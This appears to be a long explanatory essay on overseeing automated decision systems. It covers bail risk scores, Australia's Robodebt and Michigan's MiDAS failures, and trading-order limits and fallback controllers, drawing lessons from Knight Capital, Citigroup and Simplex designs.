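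The complex, tree-based model helped more with the riskiest defendants. When it and regression each identified the riskiest 1%, they agreed on only 31% of the cases. Of the people flagged only by the tree-based model, 54% missed court, compared with 40% of those flagged only by regression. A court would therefore have a better reason to use the complex model for warnings about a few extreme cases than as a rule for everybody.

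The New York study did not test a well-made checklist, and a regression on many inputs is not a checklist. The judges had advice from a six-item checklist, which covered, for example, whether the defendant had a phone and a local address, but it predicted poorly and they gave it little weight. The two-fact rule's success elsewhere suggests that a better checklist could achieve much of the gain, but the study of that rule covered only non-violent cases from another set of records. To settle the question, researchers would have to test a short checklist and a complex model on the same defendants at the same release rate.

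### A point score in a real courtroom

All of these results come from simulations in which the court obeys the rule. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what happens when a judge merely receives a score. The Public Safety Assessment uses a public formula that adds up points for a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. A second set of rules, which each county can adapt, turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, the recommendation is either cash bail or release on a signed promise.

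The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judge received a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. The published analyses cover the first 12 of the trial's 30 months.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases where a printout showed it, usually to be more lenient. In cases without a printout, the judge's decisions differed from the unseen recommendation 30.1% of the time, so the printout had some influence.

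The printout did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. A decision counts as an error if the judge released someone who then missed court, or set bail for someone who would have come anyway. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, but random assignment gives a way around this. Let *a* be the share of all defendants who were released and missed court, *b* the share given bail, and *p* the unknown share who would miss court if everyone went free. Of those given bail, *p* − *a* would have missed court, so the judge set bail needlessly for *b* − (*p* − *a*). Adding the two kinds of error gives

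error rate = 2*a* + *b* − *p*

Because *p* should be about the same in both groups, it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. In the counts that Imai and colleagues report, 2*a* + *b* is 71.5% without the printout and 72.3% with it, so the judge's error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the printout. But with about 950 cases in each group, chance could easily move this difference by 7 points in either direction. The interim data therefore cannot rule out a useful improvement or a noticeable deterioration.

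Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following the recommendation automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it, and more often on non-white defendants than on white ones. Part of the problem may be the cut-off for recommending cash bail, rather than the points that make up the score. The system recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A county could make the recommendations more lenient without changing how the score ranks defendants.

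The analyses cover a single judge. Random assignment makes them a fair test of how the printout affected this judge, but they don't show how a stricter or less careful judge would use the same advice, and New York's judges varied widely. The design could also hide an effect. If the judge learned from the printouts which facts matter most and applied the lesson to every case, decisions in both groups would improve and the difference between them would shrink.

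In a 1981 Philadelphia experiment covering 1,920 cases, researchers gave bail guidelines to a randomly chosen half of 16 judges. Kleinberg and colleagues report that these judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. Judges in some courts will evidently use a simple rule, though matching a guideline does not prove that their decisions were better.

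In the interim report *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that bail types and amounts in Dane County varied less when the judge had the printout. They found no significant difference in time spent in jail, missed court dates or new arrests, and warned that it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

### Predicting the wrong thing

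A rule can be short, public and accurate and still predict something the court should not care about. COMPAS and the three-rule list are both judged by how well they predict arrests, but an arrest depends on the police as well as the person arrested. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police arrest 20% of these offenders in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second. The arrest rates will be 6% and 12%. A perfect predictor of arrest would rate people in the second neighbourhood as twice as risky, though they offend at the same rate. A checklist has the same fault, and may make it worse by giving points for earlier arrests.

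Missed court dates are easier to record fairly, but they can also be misleading. Someone may miss a hearing because they fled or because they forgot, and a text-message reminder would help only if they forgot.

The choice of what to predict can matter more than the choice of model. In the New York simulations, at the judges' own release rate, a model trained to predict missed court dates would have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13%, while the same kind of model trained to predict those arrests directly would have reduced them by 57%. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a sentence also depends on aims such as deterrence and retribution, so predicting reoffending, or any other single outcome, more accurately does not by itself produce a better sentence.

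Rudin replies that people can detect and debate unfairness more easily in a readable model. Jung and colleagues' first bail checklist, for example, used five facts. It gave 3 points for unstable housing, as many as for repeatedly missing court, and added or subtracted points according to the type of defence lawyer. Anyone reading it could see that it would count poverty against defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and missed court dates, and the shorter rule still matched the random forest.

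Readers can spot a doubtful input this way more easily than a doubtful target. The three-rule list contains the words "predict arrest", which might prompt someone to ask how arrests come about, but it doesn't show that police catch more offenders in one neighbourhood than another. A critic needs data on policing to find that out, and would need the same data to criticise a complex model.

Simplicity may even create unfairness. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a formal model to study the tension between simple predictions and fair ones. The three-rule list shows how this tension can arise. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, so a 19-year-old man with no record and a steady job gets the same prediction as one with five earlier offences.

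Courts can also limit unfairness in a complex model by constraining its decisions, without examining how it works. Kleinberg and colleagues used their model to rank defendants within each racial group, and capped the numbers of Black and Hispanic defendants jailed at the numbers the judges had jailed. This kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. However, the court must openly use race to set the limits, which may be harder to defend in law than a checklist that leaves race out.

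## Whether people check the systems they can read

In Dane County the judge had a readable score on paper, and it made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Publishing a formula lets people find its faults, but somebody has to look for them and then get them put right. That takes four steps:

1. Someone keeps a record of what the system decided and how.
2. A person with standing reads it. Standing means the right to challenge the decision or the power to change it.
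3. That person recognises the fault.
4. The institution corrects the fault for everyone affected, because something obliges it to.

A failure at any step lengthens the time until someone stops the system, which is the last factor in the harm-before-correction identity. A readable rule makes it easier to keep a good record and should make faults easier to recognise, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the record or acts on it.

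### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments, with 3,800 members of the American public, on whether people recognise faults more easily in a readable model. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights (the clear version), while others saw only the apartment's details and the prediction (the opaque version). Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

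People who saw the clear two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-input model followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them, since it was more accurate on average than they were.

The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one of the same size with one bathroom. Anyone who can see the weights could in principle spot this error.

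| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct large mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, on the oddest apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes, on the oddest apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

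Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a screen full of numbers distracts people from noticing that an apartment is odd. The last two experiments fit this explanation. In them, the clear version neither helped nor harmed people who had already thought about each apartment for themselves, or who had seen a message pointing out an apartment's unusual combination of rooms.

More detail seems to increase people's errors. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights made larger errors on ordinary apartments than the other groups that had a model, although this comparison was unplanned. Some additive models contain dozens of curves and contour maps, which is far more detail than eight weights.

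The participants were not experts, and they earned a flat fee of $2.50 or less. A bank examiner with a week to spend on one model may do much better. The researchers themselves designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model would overprice it, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Reading the weights thus helped the researchers, who were looking for a fault, but hindered the participants, who were working through one case after another, like caseworkers or people approving an AI agent's actions.

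*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a more recent experiment in which people predicted demand for bicycles with either a transparent or an opaque model. Errors were slightly lower with the transparent model, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if transparency had no effect. The experiment supports the finding that seeing a model's workings does little for ordinary accuracy. Because it measured average error, it does not show whether transparency makes people worse at catching a single large mistake.

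*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) uses a design better suited to that problem. The researchers trained its model on data with some regions thinned out, so they know where it makes systematic errors. They test separately whether participants understand how the model works and whether participants can identify the regions where it does badly. The study compares kinds of help with explanations, so it is not a direct replication, but it is right to separate the two skills, because someone can follow every step of a calculation without noticing that it rests on a false assumption.

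### A false debt from simple arithmetic

The Australian government used an automated system, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits from July 2015 to November 2019. The system wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement with those affected.

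The amount of benefit a person could receive depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The system took the person's total pay from tax records and spread it evenly:

assumed fortnightly income = total pay ÷ days in the period × 14

If this average was more than the person had reported, the system treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person could explain it. Suppose someone earns $1,500 a fortnight in a café for half the year, then cuts down to $500 a fortnight to study and claims a student benefit. The average is $1,000, so the system uses twice the person's real income for every fortnight on the benefit. The rule is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have.

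Deanna Amato's case shows how this affected a real claim. Amato worked at a café in the year to June 2012 and began full-time study in February 2012. These details come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019).

| Item | Amount (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Pay for the year | 24,811.00 |
| Average per day, over 366 days | 67.79 |
| Assumed income per fortnight | 949.05 |
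| Debt claimed for 21 March to 26 June 2012 | 2,924.28 |
| Benefit actually paid for that period | 2,882.20 |
| Overpayment found later from employer and bank records | 1.48 |

The department first demanded more than it had paid her, because it had also assumed her payments began two weeks earlier than they did. When it finally checked the real fortnightly figures, it found it had underpaid her by $486.64 in two other fortnights.

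Several people handled Amato's file without stopping the claim. The department wrote to her in 2017 at an address she had left in 2014. In February 2018 a compliance officer looked through her records. Staff left two phone messages on consecutive days, and an officer raised the debt less than an hour after the second. The officer was following instructions to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough if nobody could reach the person. That September the government took Amato's entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant the following January.

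When Amato phoned to ask about it, another officer did a quality check and found that the start date was wrong. The officer reduced the debt to $2,504.42, but still used the same averaging rule. The department then sent her a schedule of its calculations, and she agreed to pay in instalments. The claim still stood after both the officer and Amato had seen the calculations. In June 2019 she sued, with a lawyer from Victoria Legal Aid. The department wrote to her old employer on 9 July and had an answer within a week.

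### Rulings that changed nothing

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney (2026) counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, more than the court's figure, and calculates that only about one in 2,000 of these debts, or roughly 400, reached external review. Automation had also increased the number of new debts from 20,000 a year, when staff raised them by hand, to 20,000 a week.

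Even so, those few cases were enough for an independent tribunal to recognise the fault. The tribunal, which could remake government decisions, had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017, according to Murphy. But each ruling applied only to its own case, and the department continued to use averaging for another two and a half years without asking a court to decide whether it was lawful.

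A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to call witnesses, later examined why the rulings had so little effect. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports its finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in them. An appeal would have made the cases public, so not appealing also protected the department from bad publicity. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews told the inquiry she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior officers.

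Murphy wrote that the weakness of averaging should have been obvious to the minister and senior public servants, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. On that reading, the people in charge could have understood the rule at any time but did not look hard enough. The harm went beyond money. People who objected to the settlement described severe anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and one mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt she said he did not owe.

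### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, a system that decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). People it accused could face penalties of four times the disputed sum, and the state seized wages and tax refunds.

| State review | Cases | Result |
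|---|---|---|
| First, reported in December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% were not fraud |
| Second, progress by May 2017 | About 28,000 under review | 47.5% of those reviewed so far reversed |
| Final results, August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 70% reversed |

The count for the first review comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and the May figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The later reviews show that 93% is too high an error rate for the full set of cases, though people often quote it as the rate for the whole system. The Associated Press (2017) describes 93% as the rate for decisions made by the computer system, so the other cases may have had more human involvement.

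The final review is the most revealing because it covered people who had been penalized for fraud and had not appealed. WKAR (2017) reports that the state reversed about 44,000 of these cases and was refunding $20.8 million. An agency that judged its accuracy by the number of successful appeals would have counted all the reversed penalties as correct.

Many of the accused had little chance to respond, so their silence was poor evidence of guilt. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that state auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016) reports that the appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. That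 figure alone should have led the agency to suspend the system, and records cited by Government Technology suggest officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before they stopped running it unattended in August 2015.

MiDAS is a weaker example of a readable system than Robodebt, because the people it accused could not read it, whether or not the agency's own staff could. State officials refused to say how or why it had produced the false accusations, or to confirm whether the cause was a fault in transferring records from an old computer.

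### How much readability helped afterwards

Once Amato had a lawyer, the fault was easy to prove because the averaging rule was simple. The two sides could set out the whole calculation in a few lines, and nobody needed to argue about what the system had done. The department recalculated her debt 11 weeks after she sued. In less than six months, the government conceded that raising the debt by averaging was unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

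It also allowed the court to deal with everyone else. In 2021 the court defined the invalid debts by a short list of conditions, mainly that the government had relied only on averaged tax data. If a model had weighed hundreds of facts differently for each person, the court might have had to rely on statistics or examine cases one by one. The records were less helpful. Carney explains that the department had not labelled Robodebt cases, so staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings to find the cases that had reached the tribunal.

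Still, the scheme had been running for more than four years when the government conceded. The settlement Murphy approved added A$112 million to the refunds, and the court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, almost 11 years after the scheme began.

In Michigan, reviewers established the fault by rechecking individual decisions. That method also works on an opaque system, provided someone has kept the evidence for each case. The first results became public more than three years after MiDAS launched, and Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020) reports that the courts were still dealing with the false accusations that year. Neither case shows how long a comparable opaque system would have lasted. In both, most of the delay came before anyone with power over the system made a serious attempt to check it.

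### From auditable to audited

A system is auditable if an outsider could establish what it did and whether it followed the rules, but this does not mean that anyone has checked. An auditable system is more likely to be audited when there is notice, a usable appeal, independent review and a duty to stop.

Notice has to reach the person and give them enough detail to challenge the decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments say in plain language when they automate decisions and how the process works, and open their rules to independent experts. Notice also fails if the institution treats silence as agreement. In Amato's case, the department could have asked her employer for her fortnightly pay figures before claiming a debt. Doing this in every case would have slowed the scheme considerably but prevented most of the harm.

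An appeal helps less if the money has already been taken. The commission therefore recommended that the government's benefits agency generally not start or continue recovery while a person disputes a debt. This delays collecting genuine debts, and some people will dispute a debt just to gain time. But the government can still collect those debts later, while someone who loses a tax refund may be unable to pay the rent.

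Independent reviewers should check random samples of cases rather than wait for complaints. If 70% of Michigan's unappealed cases were wrong, a random sample of ten would have contained at least three errors more than 99% of the time. Such a small sample would miss a rare fault, but it takes very little work and would have exposed this one in the first month. The apartment experiments suggest that reviewers should decide each case before seeing the system's answer. The commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

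With a duty to stop, one person's successful appeal corrects the problem for everybody. Murphy's criticism of the department suggests a workable form of this duty, in which an institution that loses a ruling on a rule must either stop using it or take the question to a higher court. A deadline would ensure that it did one or the other. A quick appeal limits the harm that a mistaken ruling could do by halting a sound programme.

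Australia has adopted part of this. Leaders of its new tribunal can refer a systemic problem to ministers and department heads, and departments then have three months to report what they have done about it, but Carney points out that nothing guarantees a remedy. Disclosure is also weak. A privacy law that takes effect on 10 December 2026 may require departments to reveal that they automate decisions, but not how they do it.

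An early test was income apportionment, another simple method of estimating fortnightly earnings, which the government had abandoned in 2020. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found it unlawful three years later, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025). In August 2024 a tribunal ruling cast doubt on how the department was recalculating the affected debts. Carney credits officials with suspending recovery fairly promptly. But in October, the Ombudsman reports, the department said it would review the debts under its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's. The tribunal referred the problem to a national oversight council, which declined to hold an inquiry.

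A system also becomes harder to stop the more an institution depends on it. Carney describes how the British government refused to change Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age, after adverse findings about how it handled irregular earnings. The government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. An institution can avoid this by deciding before launch what evidence would make it stop using the system, and by keeping another way to pay people if it does.

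## Simple checks placed around a capable system

Robodebt's faults lasted because nobody in charge looked for them, but some checks can run automatically. An overseer can restrict a capable system to proposing actions, which a much simpler program then approves or blocks. If the capable system approaches an unsafe state, the program can instead hand control to a fallback controller that is simple and well tested.

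The checker tests only whether the overseer has ruled out what the capable system proposes. It does not need the system's reasons, so the arrangement works even if the system is opaque. Securities firms have long used checks of this kind, and two expensive accidents show which ones matter most.

### The checks on a trading order

Trading programs choose the timing, price and size of orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. In an invented example, a program proposes to buy 40,000 shares at £10.20 when the market price is £10, and it already has £1.7 million at risk in earlier orders. The order must pass the checks below before it goes to an exchange.

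| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum volume | 50,000 shares | 40,000 shares | Pass |
| Maximum value | £500,000 | £408,000 | Pass |
| Price band | Within 5% of the market price | 2% above | Pass |
| Message rate | 100 messages a second | 12 in the last second | Pass |
| Total exposure | £2,000,000 | £2,108,000 with earlier orders | Block |

The order looks harmless by itself, and the checker blocks it only because of what the program has already done. The total has to include orders the exchange has not yet filled. Otherwise a program could send hundreds of orders before the first counted towards the limit.

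*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use trading algorithms to run all these kinds of check. It also requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. The switch cannot reverse completed trades, so it limits the damage only if someone uses it quickly.

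Exchanges must also run their own checks on price, volume and value, according to *Pre trade controls* by Wiener Börse, the Vienna stock exchange. An exchange may still reject an order that a firm's checker wrongly let through.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million from a software fault that lasted 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

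Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

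In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody reviewed the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting activated Power Peg on that server. Without the counting step, Power Peg kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

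The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

A limit on the size of each order would not have helped. The trades totaled 397 million shares but averaged only about 100 shares each. Knight had a price limit, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had.

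Two other checks would have caught the fault. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed a mismatch as soon as Power Peg overfilled its first order. The other check is a limit on total exposure. Knight's systems put the unexplained trades in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router within about a second.

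A limit that low might also have interrupted normal business. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses were proportional to position size, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

Knight relied on people instead. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

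Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the American market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule had applied for more than a year by then, and Knight had concluded from its own review that it complied. In that review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

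### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had many more working checks but still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined it £61.6 million in total. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through each stage.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the form created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

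The trader looked at a figure that should have shown the basket's value. The software normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so it used −1 as the price. The screen showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them came from hard limits, which the trader could not override, and the rest from soft limits. The trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read them all, but instead overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A final box showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

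| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The next system did not accept orders, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained open to further selling | 42 | $24.6 billion |

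The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order about 14 minutes after placing it. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken order but 24 times the intended sale. Within five minutes of the start of selling, an index of European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day, which probably limited the damage.

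The most important missing check was a hard limit on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. London had a hard limit only on each stock within a basket, set at $2 billion, more than 30 times the value of the intended sale. Citigroup reduced that limit to $250 million three days after the accident and added a basket limit in London the following week.

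### Who can override a limit

A hard limit that is too low blocks genuine business, so firms tend to set hard limits high and add lower soft limits to flag suspicious orders that may be legitimate. In London, Citigroup's soft limits were $50 million for a single stock and $100 million for a basket. The mistake triggered both, but they had no effect because the person who made it could dismiss the warnings.

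A soft limit is more useful if someone else has to approve the override. EU rules allow a firm to submit an order that its checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk staff must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it. The trader therefore can't override the limit alone, but the firm can still let an unusual trade go ahead.

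Temporary changes to a limit need similar care. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a stock after its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, it raised that threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident two years later. The control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, and the FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, recommends in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms return temporary limits to their original values and record why staff released any order that a soft limit had stopped.

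### What the rules require now

The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, counted in total for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also reject orders that breach price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these controls, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule.

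European firms must carry out the checks described earlier. The trader and an independent risk function must also both monitor the firm's algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. A firm is not exempt because a person approves each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading still counts as algorithmic if a computer has set any part of an order, such as its price or timing.

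A European review in 2024 found that most firms had pre-trade checks, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA responded with a briefing that gives more detailed, non-binding guidance. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS reads the briefing as treating hard limits as mandatory and soft ones as strongly recommended. ESMA also suggests that firms consider new tests whenever they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

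American brokers have similar weaknesses. FINRA reports finding firms that had unreasonable limits, exempted certain types of order from their price checks, or used an outside company's controls without understanding how they worked.

### Fallback controllers in aircraft and machinery

Blocking a trading order is usually safe because the trader can wait. An aircraft in flight cannot pause, so a checker that rejects the capable controller's command must be able to hand over to another controller.

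In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, a general design for placing simple checks around a capable system. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a switch that chooses between them. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

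The switch must act before the system becomes unsafe, while the simple controller can still rescue it. Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback can bring the system back to safety. The rule is then:

keep the capable controller only if every state it could reach before the next check is in *R*

A warehouse vehicle is moving towards a wall at 4 metres a second. The capable controller can speed it up by at most 1 metre per second every second, and the fallback can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. If the checker measures the distance to the wall every half second, the vehicle could travel another 2.1 metres and reach 4.5 metres a second before the next check. The fallback would then need 4.5²/(2 × 2), or about 5.1 metres, to stop it. The checker must hand control to the fallback if the wall is less than about 7.2 metres away.

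If the check runs ten times a second, the distance at which it must take over falls to about 4.6 metres. More frequent checks let the capable controller work closer to the wall without reducing safety. With a cruder rule, such as taking over one metre from the wall, a vehicle travelling at this speed would still hit the wall at about 3.5 metres a second.

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The 2021 edition of ASTM International's standard practice for it, F3269, describes how a safety monitor can switch from a complex function to a simpler recovery function. The F-16 fighter has used a related system since 2014, with the human pilot as the capable controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path of an automatic recovery and takes over only when the aircraft is about to lose its last chance of clearing the ground. Taking over earlier would be safer for the aircraft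 but would interfere with pilots who were flying low on purpose.

In an industrial press, one controller can plan the movements while a separate circuit cuts the power if someone opens the guard. The safety circuit can stay small and easy to test however elaborate the main controller becomes. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum discuss this kind of separation in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

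### Why the fallback should be simple

An engineer could instead build several capable controllers and combine their outputs by voting. Sha questions the common belief that such diversity makes software robust, because each extra program takes part of the development budget.

The University of Illinois slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* use *e*^(−*λt*) for the chance that a program with failure rate *λ* runs for time *t* without failing. Assume that *λ* doubles if a program is twice as complex and halves if its developers spend twice as much effort on it. In the table, a single complex program that receives the whole development budget has *λt* = 0.1, and the fallback is one tenth as complex.

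| How developers spend the budget | Chance that the whole system fails |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs that vote, with a third of the budget each | 16.7% |
| One complex program with 80% of the budget and a simple fallback with 20% | 0.6% |

Voting does worse than a single program here because each of the three voting programs is much less reliable than the single one. Voting does better when the programs are more reliable. If the single program failed 1% of the time, three voting programs would fail about 0.3% of the time, and the program with a fallback about 0.006%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that programs fail independently and that the switch always works.

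This arrangement works especially well when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Suppose a fast but untrustworthy program sorts a list of 1,000 numbers, and can only swap numbers, not change them. A checker needs 999 comparisons to confirm that each number is at least as large as the one before. If the list is out of order or the program takes too long, a slow but proven method sorts it again, which may take 499,500 comparisons. The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and engineers can replace that program without proving anything about the new one.

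### Cheaper than a weaker model

A weaker model gives up some accuracy on every decision. A checker costs something only when it wrongly blocks a good action, apart from the cost of building and running it. It is the cheaper choice when

share of actions wrongly blocked × cost of each wrong block < average loss per action from using the weaker model

Suppose a firm makes 10,000 trades a day, and a readable program would earn £1 less per trade than an opaque one. Switching to the readable program would cost £10,000 a day. Keeping the opaque program and adding a checker that wrongly blocks 20 trades a day, at £50 each, would cost £1,000 a day. The checker would have to wrongly block more than 200 trades a day before the readable program became cheaper.

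A simpler trading program might not have prevented the accidents at Knight or Citigroup. Knight's losses came from an old function with a missing counter, and Citigroup's from a number entered in the wrong field. Limits on total exposure and basket size would have contained both accidents without anyone having to foresee the cause.

A checker does not stop ordinary mistakes within the limits it enforces, such as refusing a loan to a good applicant. An overseer worried about those mistakes needs a more accurate model, or one whose faults people can find more easily.

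### Where the arrangement fails

A checker can share a fault with the system it checks. At Citigroup, the missing price data produced the misleading figure of −58,000,000 and kept the warning about the basket's total from displaying a value. Suppose a capable system fails in 1% of cases and its checker misses 1% of failures. If the checker's misses are independent of the system's failures, about one case in 10,000 fails undetected. If a tenth of the system's failures come from bad data that also disables the checker, about 11 in 10,000 do. A checker should therefore use its own data and block the action when those data are missing. FINRA recommends having substitute data ready, such as the previous day's closing price, to avoid unnecessary stoppages.

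Many permitted actions can also add up to harm, as Knight's 100-share trades did. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* reports that ESMA expects cumulative checks, so that a program cannot avoid a limit by splitting a large order. But a firm's checker counts only that firm's orders. If many firms sell at once, every order may pass while the market falls sharply, which is why exchanges also have trading halts.

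A fallback may not work when it is needed, because nobody has used it for years. Returning to the previous version of a program is a common fallback, but at Knight it spread the fault to seven more servers. People can also be out of practice. On the morning of Citigroup's accident, the team that normally watched for suspended orders was on leave. The team covering for it did not usually do that work, and escalated none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA, and that team sent its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

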